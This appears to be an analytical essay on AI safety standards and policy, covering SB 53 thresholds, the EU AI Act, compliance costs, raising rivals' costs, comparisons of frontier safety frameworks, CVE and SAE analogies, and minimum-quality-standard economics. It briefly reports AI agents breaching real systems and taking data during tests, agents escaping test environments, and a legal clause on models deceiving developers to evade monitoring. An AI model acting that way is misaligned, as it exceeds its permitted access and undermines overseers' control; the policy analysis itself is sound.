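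Interviewees blamed the low take-up partly on the number of competing documents, and described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the choice. The Frontier Model Forum, the engineering consortium MLCommons and government AI institutes all publish guidance or tests that serve much the same purpose as a standard. These bodies work faster than ISO and more closely with the leading developers. A firm that wants to do as little as possible can pick the least demanding document and truthfully say that it follows recognised guidance.

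Developers have more documents to choose from than they did at the time of the interviews. The White House accord of September 2026 added another set of promises. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced that the British institute would work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", though the institute does not plan to make them mandatory. This fits the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommended. But until a formal committee takes up the results, small developers have another document to read and no clear guidance on which one matters.

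The other main obstacle is the lack of dominant customers. In some industries, a few large buyers can impose a standard on everyone who sells to them. Legal scholars call this the "New Wal-Mart effect", after the retailer whose suppliers can hardly afford to lose its business. AI models have buyers in almost every industry, and none accounts for much of the market. There are also few sellers of the best models, so a hospital group that demanded a certificate from OpenAI would have little leverage.

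Interviewees also doubted that a certificate for a language model would keep its value, because developers change their models often. Some preferred to certify the organisation instead, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. This avoids a new audit for every update, but it gives customers less information about the model they are buying.

### State laws that exempt the laggards

Governments can overcome weak demand for standards by writing them into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a mild example. It requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches incorporating national and international standards, but it does not require the developer to adopt any particular one (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

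It does have to comply with its own framework, however, and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. A developer that wrote "we follow INCITS 594" into its framework would therefore be making a promise the state could enforce, even though the standard is voluntary. But the risk of penalties also gives a cautious company a reason to describe its use of standards vaguely.

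A company counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer that meets only the compute condition has lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting critical safety incidents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that few models exceeded the compute threshold when the law passed.

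The legislature chose to leave smaller companies out. The act's findings mention the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also acknowledge that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes made to address opponents' concerns raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

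As a result, the law's main duties probably don't apply to any of the four developers in the AI Safety Index that fall below even a modest baseline, which are the firms a floor is meant to lift. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold. The other three, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, seem to fall short on compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 in which only three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Outsiders can only estimate these figures.

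The compute threshold also misses many of the leaders' models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold, as a commenter pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post.

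Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the line to 10²⁵ for large developers. The lower line might still not have covered the incident, because SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage, and OpenAI's agents took a limited amount of data. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only when this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

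A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. For example, if the computation needed for a given capability halved every six months, followers could build a model as dangerous as one the law was written for within two years, and the law would not cover them.

To catch this problem, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The department must consider the thresholds used in international standards. A standards committee that agreed on a better measure than compute could therefore influence which firms the law covers, though the legislature would still have to pass the change.

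CSIS reports that the final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds as California's law. Illinois went further in SB 315 by requiring outside evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, still lists which companies to cover among the choices the state has to make. Its advice could matter beyond California because California's law was a model for the other two.

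### Europe and Congress

The EU's AI Act covers many more developers. As CSIS explains, basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, a developer must also evaluate its model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Epoch AI's list had around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's higher threshold covers about 18 of the listed models, compared with three for California's. The EU's AI Office can also apply the full duties to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough.

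Roberts and Ziosi expect many firms to use the European standards that carry a presumption of compliance with the act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, produce these standards and will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly. Researchers at the European Commission judged other ISO/IEC standards inadequate for the act's purposes, so a company that already holds an international certificate may have more work to do in Europe.

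The act can reach small suppliers as well, because it regulates software for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, whatever the supplier's size. It also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but it would be much harder to enforce against a company that has no European office and posts its model weights online.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This power could reach foreign and smaller developers if the final definitions included them. However, none of the proposals has passed, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

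*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a more direct link between standards and law. Federal agencies would be able to start a formal standard-setting process and then hold companies to the result. A consensus committee would supply the details, and firms that disliked them would still have to comply. This would do the most to strengthen the case for raising the floor, provided that the law did not copy California's thresholds.

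### Government buyers, corporate customers and insurers

A government can also make a standard a condition of its contracts without passing a new law. Britain has required Cyber Essentials for some government contracts since 2014. In the United States, a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own, so a finished INCITS 594 would be an obvious text to cite.

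Purchasing rules reach companies that want the government's money, including leading developers, cloud providers and contractors that use AI in their work, but not a developer that never bids. The two House committees that investigated Chinese open-weight models recommended barring the models from federal contract work. A complete ban would reduce the government's exposure to those models but give Z.ai or DeepSeek no reason to improve. A rule that admitted any model that passed published safety tests would give them a reason, if security officials would accept a Chinese model at all.

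Corporate customers have the most influence over small suppliers. A start-up that sells software to one large bank can't easily refuse if the bank asks for a certificate. AI CERTs reports that cloud customers now ask new suppliers for proof of compliance, although a company in the certification business has reason to emphasise this demand. Customers have much less influence over the leading developers, for the reasons that Roberts and Ziosi give. They have almost none over a developer whose weights they download, because they have no contract with it and pay it nothing. They can still ask a supplier that builds a product on those weights to test the product.

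Insurers may profit from offering certified firms lower premiums even if certification doesn't change how firms behave, as long as the firms that choose to certify are already more careful. A discount would therefore be weak evidence that the standard makes anyone safer.

The discount also has to be large enough to matter. Suppose a deployer pays $40,000 a year for insurance and an audit costs $50,000. A 10 per cent discount would save the deployer $4,000 a year, which gives it little reason to get the audit. If the insurer refused to cover uncertified firms, the incentive would be much stronger, but some firms would go without insurance.

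Insurance works better for everyday failures than for catastrophes, which are too rare for insurers to price from past claims. Policies also cap payouts, and a small lab can lose no more than it owns. If a lab worth $50 million could cause $10 billion of damage, it would pay for only 0.5 per cent of the harm before going bankrupt, and its insurance premium would reflect only that share.

### Which firms each route reaches

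The table separates foreign open-weight developers from other fast followers, although a company such as Z.ai belongs to both groups.

| | California and New York laws | EU AI Act | Government purchasing | Corporate customers | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yes, for models above the compute line | Yes | Yes | Little influence | Weak, since they can absorb ordinary losses |
| Fast followers | Only above both thresholds | Yes, if they offer models in the EU | If they bid | Some influence | Some |
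| Foreign open-weight developers | Mostly exempt | In law, but hard to enforce | Can exclude their models | Almost no influence, since downloads are free | Almost none |
| Smaller labs | Exempt from the main duties | Basic duties, or more for dangerous models | If they bid | Strong influence if they sell to large firms | Some, if they buy cover |
| Deployers | No | Mainly in high-risk uses | Government contractors | Those that supply large firms | Yes |

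Deployers and small commercial suppliers are open to the most kinds of pressure, and foreign open-weight developers, which include some of the best-documented laggards, are open to the fewest. Endorsement by Chinese regulators still looks like the most promising way to reach the Chinese firms among them. China often adopts ISO texts as recommended national standards, but it would be less likely to adopt an American text such as INCITS 594.

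### What compliance costs a smaller lab

Legislators exempt small firms because compliance can be expensive for them. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written when the revenue threshold was still $100 million, defends the bill on the grounds that it would impose duties only on the largest and wealthiest developers and so spare small open-source projects an unreasonable burden.

The difficulty is that much of the cost does not depend on a firm's size. A lab with ten employees needs an audit, written procedures and someone who understands the standard, just as a large developer does. Suppose that compliance costs a fixed amount *F* each year plus a fraction *v* of the firm's budget *B*, for work that grows with the firm. The cost as a share of the budget is then

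(*F* + *vB*) / *B* = *F*/*B* + *v*.

The first term is tiny for a large firm but can be ruinous for a small one. The figures below are illustrative and assume that *v* is 0.5 per cent and that *F* is $1.5 million under uniform duties. Under tiered duties, the two smallest labs have simpler requirements with a fixed cost of $150,000.

| Developer | Annual budget | Cost under uniform duties | Cost under tiered duties |
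|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fast follower | $200 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Smaller lab | $10 million | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Very small lab | $3 million | 50.5% | 5.5% |

A lab that would have to spend half its budget on compliance will decline a voluntary standard. If the standard is compulsory, the lab may close, move or sell itself to a larger company. Total risk might fall in each case, but no one would have learned better practice from the standard.

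High cost alone does not justify an exemption, because a small lab can build a dangerous model. Suppose a lab has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $10 million a year, so a standard that cut the risk by a fifth would save $2 million a year on average, more than the $1.5 million fixed cost. For a lab with the same revenue but a 0.001 per cent chance, the standard would save only $20,000 a year. Strict requirements should therefore depend mainly on what a model can do, while revenue is more useful for deciding who needs help paying for them.

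### Whether the leaders gain from their rivals' costs

A more suspicious version of the cost objection is that the leading developers support standards to burden their competitors. The economists Salop and Scheffman gave the general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. When the rivals have to charge more, the company can raise its own price too, and it gains if the price it can charge for the same output rises by more than its average cost.

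Suppose a developer sells 100 subscriptions. A standard adds 10 cents to its cost per subscription and $1 to each rival's, and the market price rises by 50 cents. If the developer keeps all its customers, it earns an extra 40 cents on each subscription, or $40 in total. Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs could be a more attractive strategy than selling below cost to drive a rival out, because the developer doesn't have to lose money first and benefits even if the rival survives.

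A standard that requires nothing new of the leaders fits this theory well, because it adds almost nothing to their costs, while firms below the baseline have to pay for every required practice they currently leave out. The same standard can therefore fit both the floor argument and the objection. A fixed cost such as an annual audit does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it would affect prices mainly by forcing small labs out or discouraging new ones.

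A purely voluntary standard can do little of this harm, because a rival can ignore it. The danger grows when laws or large customers require the standard, but those requirements also bring it to more laggards, so anyone who wants a wider reach has to take the objection more seriously.

Large companies have the opportunity to shape standards to their advantage. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that small and medium-sized firms were underrepresented, and one estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Large companies can place experts on several national committees at once, which can give them influence over several votes because each country has one vote in ISO. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that ISO's faster procedures carry a greater risk of capture because texts receive less scrutiny.

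Besides supporting INCITS 594, the Frontier Model Forum commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI systems. Its letter, *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), offers NIST the expertise of the Forum's member firms. The offer has an innocent explanation, since those firms have done much of the testing that such a standard would describe. But a committee that hears mainly from them may write procedures that only a large safety team can follow.

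CSIS reports fierce opposition to mandatory outside evaluation in New York, and legislators removed it from both the New York and California bills. This opposition shows little about what large companies would want from a rule that covered everyone, because the bills would have exempted most small developers. Large developers that mainly wanted to burden small ones would have more reason to support compulsory audits with high fixed costs if small developers also had to undergo them.

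OpenAI's federal plan also seems to fit the theory only partly. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, the plan would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Because California and New York mostly exempt smaller labs, copying their thresholds would do little to raise those labs' costs. OpenAI would benefit more from one set of rules. Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold would extend the rules to some competitors, but McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

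This evidence doesn't establish that leaders are using AI standards to weaken small rivals, but they have an incentive to do so, and it will grow if certificates become compulsory. A useful check is to ask which failure each requirement prevents and whether a small lab could prevent that failure more cheaply. A rule that every developer must isolate dangerous tests passes easily, but a rule that every developer must have a separate safety department does not, because a small lab could give the same authority to one person.

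### Making a standard cheaper to use

Free access to standards is a simple remedy, but it addresses only a small part of the cost. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. A firm may need several such documents, since standards often refer to one another, but even ten at that price would cost about a thousandth of the $1.5 million fixed cost in the illustration above. *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposed that professional organisations set up funds to help people access AI standards. Free texts would help most with firms that want to copy good practice without getting certified, and with students or researchers checking what a standard contains.

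Shared tools can save more because they replace staff time. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for documenting AI models and datasets and asked for comments by 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes the templates as a starting point for organisations with limited resources. NIST plans to revise the templates and then offer them to a standards body.

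NIST calls such a document a "zero draft". NIST collects suggestions, publishes an outline and writes a detailed text before any committee begins formal work. Someone at a small lab can comment on the text without spending 18 months learning committee procedure. This should reduce the large companies' advantage a little, although they can comment too and will still have more people at the meetings when the formal committee takes over.

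Templates help most with paperwork, which is seldom the hardest part of compliance. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires specialists, whom a small lab is unlikely to employ. A government institute could run the same test for many labs and spread the cost of the specialists among them. If this cut the fixed cost for the $10 million lab from $1.5 million to $300,000, full compliance would take 3.5 per cent of its budget instead of 15.5 per cent, and the lab would not need an exemption from the tests that matter most.

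## Judging what a shared vocabulary is worth

A government institute that tested models for many labs would have to report the results in terms that every lab understood the same way. AI developers do not have such terms yet. A consensus standard could supply them even if it changed nobody's safety practice, and the leading developers would benefit too.

### What common terms make possible

If two developers announce that a model is below the dangerous level for biology, a customer can compare the claims only if both mean the same level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published their own policies. Comparing every pair of policies would take 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 comparisons. With a common set of terms, each developer would explain its policy once, so 12 explanations would be enough.

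Common terms also let companies learn from each other's accidents. Suppose each of the twelve has an agent escape from a test environment once every five years on average. A shared database would then collect 12 / 5 = 2.4 cases a year. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. If one company files such an event under "security breach" and another under "misaligned behaviour", a search for either term misses some cases.

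Contracts have the same problem. A hospital might require its software supplier to report every "serious incident" within three days. The supplier may count only events that injured a patient, while the hospital also meant wrong doses that a nurse caught in time. They would probably discover the disagreement after something had gone wrong. Loose wording can also spread from companies into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Auditors also need terms with fixed meanings, and the signatories of the White House accord still lack one for its "critical areas".

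Leading developers have their own reasons to want a shared vocabulary. A careful developer can prove that it is careful only if outsiders can compare its claims with a rival's. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become before they show adequate safeguards. Rivals can hardly keep to the same limit if each measures it differently, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a common yardstick.

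### Three frameworks side by side

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how far the field is from a common language. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

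| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main biological threshold | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" | "High" | "CBRN uplift level 1", a "critical capability level" |
| Whom the model helps | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Novices with basic relevant training | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they could do | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
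| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Another biological threshold | Higher: replacing world-leading specialists in work on novel weapons | Higher: "Critical", such as helping an expert develop a novel threat | Lower: a "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm |
| Top cyber threshold | None in the policy's table | "Critical": finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks on such targets | "Cyber uplift level 1": enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

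The three main biological thresholds address a similar worry, but a model could cross one and not another because Google's depends on a person's resources, while the other two depend on training. They would classify a wealthy amateur and a poor chemist differently.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task without AI, 6 per cent with the best models of 2023 and 9 per cent with a new model. If a model counts as "dangerous" when it at least doubles the chance, the new model is dangerous compared with no AI (4.5 times) but not compared with the best 2023 models (1.5 times). Two honest developers could run the same experiment and publish opposite conclusions. Anthropic uses 2023 as an example baseline, but only for its higher threshold.

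"Critical" is the most confusing word in the table. Google uses it for the main thresholds in its framework, while OpenAI uses it for the upper of two levels. A model can meet Google's cyber threshold just by giving a human attacker enough help, so it could plausibly reach Google's critical level while OpenAI would rate it High. Readers would learn little from a headline that a model had "reached the critical level" unless it named the company.

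OpenAI's use of the word "Critical" has also confused people. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework allowed this. It requires the company to reduce a Critical model's risks sufficiently, both during development and before release, but does not require the model to stay in the laboratory. Critical describes what a model can do, but a reader could easily mistake it for a judgment that the finished product is unsafe.

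The words for harm are no clearer. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's definition but fall short of "severe" under OpenAI's. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with California's definition in a separate document. The glossary in Google's framework does not define "severe".

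### What the frameworks leave out

Nine months before the latest of these texts, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with general risk management standards. It found that the frameworks tend not to define risk, seldom explain why thresholds are set where they are, and leave unclear how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It is also unclear whether thresholds in different areas, such as biology and automated AI research, represent equal amounts of risk.

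Aviation has a defined safety threshold of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. AI developers mostly have test scores. OpenAI's models went from 27 to 76 per cent on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. Those scores show that the models improved quickly, but nobody knows how to convert them into the chance of a damaging attack.

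Some confusion arises because the two fields use "evaluation" differently. In risk management, "risk evaluation" means comparing the estimated risk with set criteria and deciding what to do. AI developers use "model evaluation" to mean the tests themselves. An auditor who asked for a risk evaluation might therefore receive a set of scores without a decision, which is roughly what xAI published about Grok 4.1.

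The established standards are also an imperfect source of shared terms. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, the general standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the first definition, a missed sales target is a risk. These standards also give little guidance on reporting serious incidents or having outsiders test a model, which some of the frameworks cover.

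The comparison relied on published documents, so a company may have clearer definitions internally. Google has since adopted more of the risk managers' language. Its 2026 framework separates inherent risk (before safeguards) from residual risk (what remains after them), a distinction that would have helped with the confusion over OpenAI's Critical rating.

### ISO/IEC 22989 and its revision

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that standards bodies usually begin a new field with vocabulary, and did so with AI. ISO/IEC 22989 defines general terms for AI, machine learning, data, neural networks and trustworthiness, as well as the stages of a system's life and the roles of the organisations involved. It distinguishes the producer that develops an AI system from the provider that offers it to customers, so a contract can specify which of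 them must fix a fault.

The standard also has a seven-level scale of automation. A system is "autonomous" only at the top level, where it can change its own goals or intended domain without outside control. Most of the "autonomous agents" that companies now sell to book travel or write software would rank lower. This precise definition has existed since 2022, but marketing departments have had no reason to follow it.

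ISO and the IEC published the standard in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. They are now amending it to add terms for generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's products (ISO/IEC, 2025). That work began in May 2024, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a project record from Germany's standards body. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) lists the European version for publication in March 2027, almost three years after the work began. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, before the first was finished.

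This is slow but still useful, because basic terms such as "generative AI" do not change with every new model. However, the amendment covers generative AI in general, so it will probably not settle what counts as severe harm or which baseline to use. INCITS 594, the planned American standard for frontier risks, would be a more natural place for those definitions.

### CVE, a common name for each flaw

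Computer security had a similar problem with names in the 1990s. Each scanning tool and mailing list had its own name for the same software flaw. A company whose two scanners found 100 and 80 flaws could not easily tell whether it had 100 distinct flaws, 180, or some number in between.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) in 1999 with 321 entries. CVE gives each publicly known flaw a number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a piece of software inside thousands of other products. The flaw set off a worldwide rush for fixes in December 2021, and software makers, researchers and customers could all search for the same number. Hundreds of organisations now assign CVE numbers, and they published about 40,000 in 2024.

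A CVE number identifies a flaw, and a separate scoring system rates how dangerous it is, so people can agree on which flaw they are discussing while they argue about how bad it is. AI developers often combine identification and rating. To report that a model has reached "High", a company has to use one word both to describe what the model did and to judge its importance.

CVE numbers only identify software flaws, but they made it possible to write a precise rule about fixing them. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair every flaw on a list of those known to be used by attackers, normally within two weeks for newer flaws. The list identifies each flaw by its CVE number, so agencies can check their compliance automatically. Researchers can't measure how much safer CVE has made the world, because there is no comparable world without it, but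 its near-universal use is good evidence that competitors value having common names.

Even so, a shared name does not make counts comparable. In February 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began assigning their own CVE numbers. They gave one to almost any repaired bug that might affect security, so the number of Linux entries rose sharply even though the software had not suddenly become worse. A database of AI incidents would need a rule for what counts as an incident. Otherwise, the developers who reported most conscientiously would look the most dangerous.

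Somebody also has to pay for the list. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's government contract only about a day before it would have expired.

### SAE J3016, the levels of driving automation

In 2014 SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, published J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car also drives itself in certain conditions, but nobody has to take over while those conditions hold. At Level 5 it drives itself in all conditions. The standard sets no safety requirements for any level.

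The levels soon entered law. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, replaced its own scale with SAE's in 2016, and California requires permits for testing cars at Levels 3 to 5 on public roads. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes that involved Level 2 systems or higher. The first results listed 392 Level 2 crashes over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. The regulator could hardly have pooled these reports without a common definition, but it warned against using them to rank companies, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and they transmitted crash data automatically, while other makers might learn of a crash only if the customer complained.

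The levels have not kept drivers from misunderstanding their cars. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on five Level 2 systems, identified only by brand name. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's Autopilot, compared with at most 33 per cent for each of the other systems. All five required the driver's constant attention. The survey tested brand names, not the SAE levels, so the fault it found was in the marketing. But it does show that a sound engineering definition does little to protect customers who never see it.

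Critics also blame the levels themselves. The numbers look like a ranking of quality, although a Level 3 car could be more dangerous than a Level 2 car if its driver is slow to take over. Some companies advertise "Level 2+", which is not in the standard. In 2021 SAE tried to make the difference between the levels clearer by labelling Levels 1 and 2 as driver support.

A company can also influence which level applies, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Tesla told California that its Full Self-Driving feature for city streets was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. The feature therefore fell outside the state's permit rules for testing, even though its name suggested a much higher level. AI developers could have similar influence if their duties depended on whether they described a model as a research prototype or a product.

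### Which words to settle first

A CVE number does not directly rank a company's product, so companies have little to gain by disputing it. An SAE level can determine which laws apply to a car and how impressive it sounds, which gives companies more reason to distort what the level means. Names for AI incidents and model versions would work more like CVE numbers, and levels of dangerous capability more like SAE levels. It therefore makes sense to start with incidents and versions, where developers have less reason to distort the terms.

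A committee could easily define capability levels too early. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. Two of the revisions changed how it defines the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, a threshold that Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its older term "AI Safety Level" first referred to both models and safeguards, then only to safeguards, and Anthropic no longer uses it to define what future models will need. A standard that copied the 2023 meaning would have been out of date before most committees could have published it.

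A safer approach is to standardise the questions that developers must answer for every threshold: whom the model helps, what they could then do, what baseline this is compared with and how much harm could follow. Each developer would still choose its own answers, and could revise them without waiting for a committee. This would not make lax thresholds stricter, but it would let outsiders identify them. In the table above, they would have noticed at once that Anthropic's main biological threshold has no stated baseline and that Google's does not specify how much harm is "severe".

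Shared terms can also hide a lack of commitment. Anthropic and Google both refer to the security levels that RAND, an American research institute, devised for protecting model weights. For AI that can fully automate AI research, both recommend roughly Level 4, which is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers. But Google adopts RAND's goals without its list of concrete measures, so two companies at "Level 4" could have quite different protections. Neither company promises to reach the level regardless of what its rivals do. A reader who saw the same level in both documents could therefore mistake a shared term for an agreement to secure the companies' most dangerous models.

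## Checking what a floor does to the leaders

When two companies can both claim "Level 4" security, the better protected one gets less credit for its extra effort. A standard can therefore affect firms that already exceed it. The case for raising the floor depends on this effect doing no harm, and some supporters hope that better followers will push the leaders to improve too. Economists have modeled these effects, but for ordinary products whose quality buyers can judge.

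### When a weaker rival has to improve

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled an industry in which some firms already exceed a compulsory minimum quality, and found that these firms still raise their quality when the minimum is introduced. Firms compete harder on price when their products are similar in quality, so when the standard forces the weaker firm to improve its product, the better firm improves its own to keep it distinct.

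A version with two firms shows how large the effect is. Each person buys at most one product and values quality *q* at *t* × *q*, where the taste *t* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Developing a product costs *q*²/2, and each copy sold costs nothing. The firms choose their quality first and their prices second. If the leader's quality is *s* and the rival's is *l*, the leader charges 2*s*(*s* − *l*)/(4*s* − *l*) and sells to a fraction 2*s*/(4*s* − *l*) of people. Its profit is the product of the two, minus the development cost:

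4*s*²(*s* − *l*)/(4*s* − *l*)² − *s*²/2.

Without a standard, the rival chooses a quality of about 0.048 and the leader about 0.253. If a standard forces the rival up by about 24 per cent, to 0.060, the leader's most profitable choice rises by only less than 1 per cent, to 0.255. Buyers gain because the leader's price falls by about 4 per cent while its product gets slightly better. The leader's profit falls by about 8 per cent.

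The leader also has very little reason to respond. If it left its quality at 0.253, it would give up only about 0.01 per cent of its profit. Almost any cost of changing the product would exceed that.

### A third firm, or a limited supply

Small changes to the model can reverse Ronnen's conclusions. In 1998 the economist Carlo Scarpa added a third firm, and Rouviere and Soubeyran cite his result as showing that Ronnen's finding depends on there being only two. When the weakest of the three firms improves its quality, the middle firm cuts its price to keep its customers. The lower price also draws some buyers away from the leader, so the leader earns less from extra quality.

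Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept two firms but had them choose how much to supply, with prices adjusting afterwards. This may suit AI developers that have to secure computing capacity long before they sell it. Valletti found that a mild standard always reduces total welfare, the sum of what buyers and firms gain. That reverses Ronnen's verdict on whether the standard is worthwhile, but it does not mean that the leader's quality falls. With the same buyers and development costs as before, it still rises a little:

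| Market | Weakest firm's quality | Leader's quality | Change at the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that set prices | 0.048 to 0.060 | 0.2533 to 0.2552 | 0.8% higher |
| Three firms that set prices | 0.0095 to 0.0118 | 0.2527 to 0.2525 | Less than 0.1% lower |
| Two firms that set quantities | 0.090 to 0.112 | 0.2519 to 0.2529 | 0.4% higher |

In every row, the weakest firm improves by about 24 per cent and the leader hardly changes. Pezzino (2010), in *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms Under Cournot Competition*, combined the two changes and found that average quality rises when three firms compete on quantity, unlike in Scarpa's model. The direction of the effect depends on details that nobody knows about the AI industry.

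Valletti's measure of welfare also leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and preventing that harm is the main reason for having an AI safety standard. Ronnen notes that the case for a minimum standard is stronger when high-quality products benefit other people, and gives safety products as an example.

A demanding standard could have a larger effect by driving the weaker firm out of the market, a possibility that Rouviere and Soubeyran point out the early models ignored. In the first version above, the weaker firm can no longer cover its costs once the standard requires it to roughly double its quality. Just short of that point, the leader's quality is about 0.264, or 4 per cent above where it started. Once the rival leaves, the leader's best choice drops to 0.250, slightly lower than with no standard, and only half of consumers buy anything. The cost of compliance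 for small labs therefore also affects how the leaders behave.

### Who can see how safe a developer is

The buyers in these models know how good each product is and pay more for a better one. A hospital can tell whether a chatbot gives sensible answers, but it can't see whether the developer isolates its agents during tests. Even if it could, it would have little reason to pay for isolation that mainly protects other people.

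Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, considered goods whose quality consumers cannot observe before they buy. A firm will keep quality high only if that earns it a higher price, and competition for customers can eliminate this premium. Kranton concluded that industry associations may then be needed to set quality standards and punish members that fall short. Without a premium for safety, the leader in Ronnen's model would have no reason to stay ahead of a rising floor.

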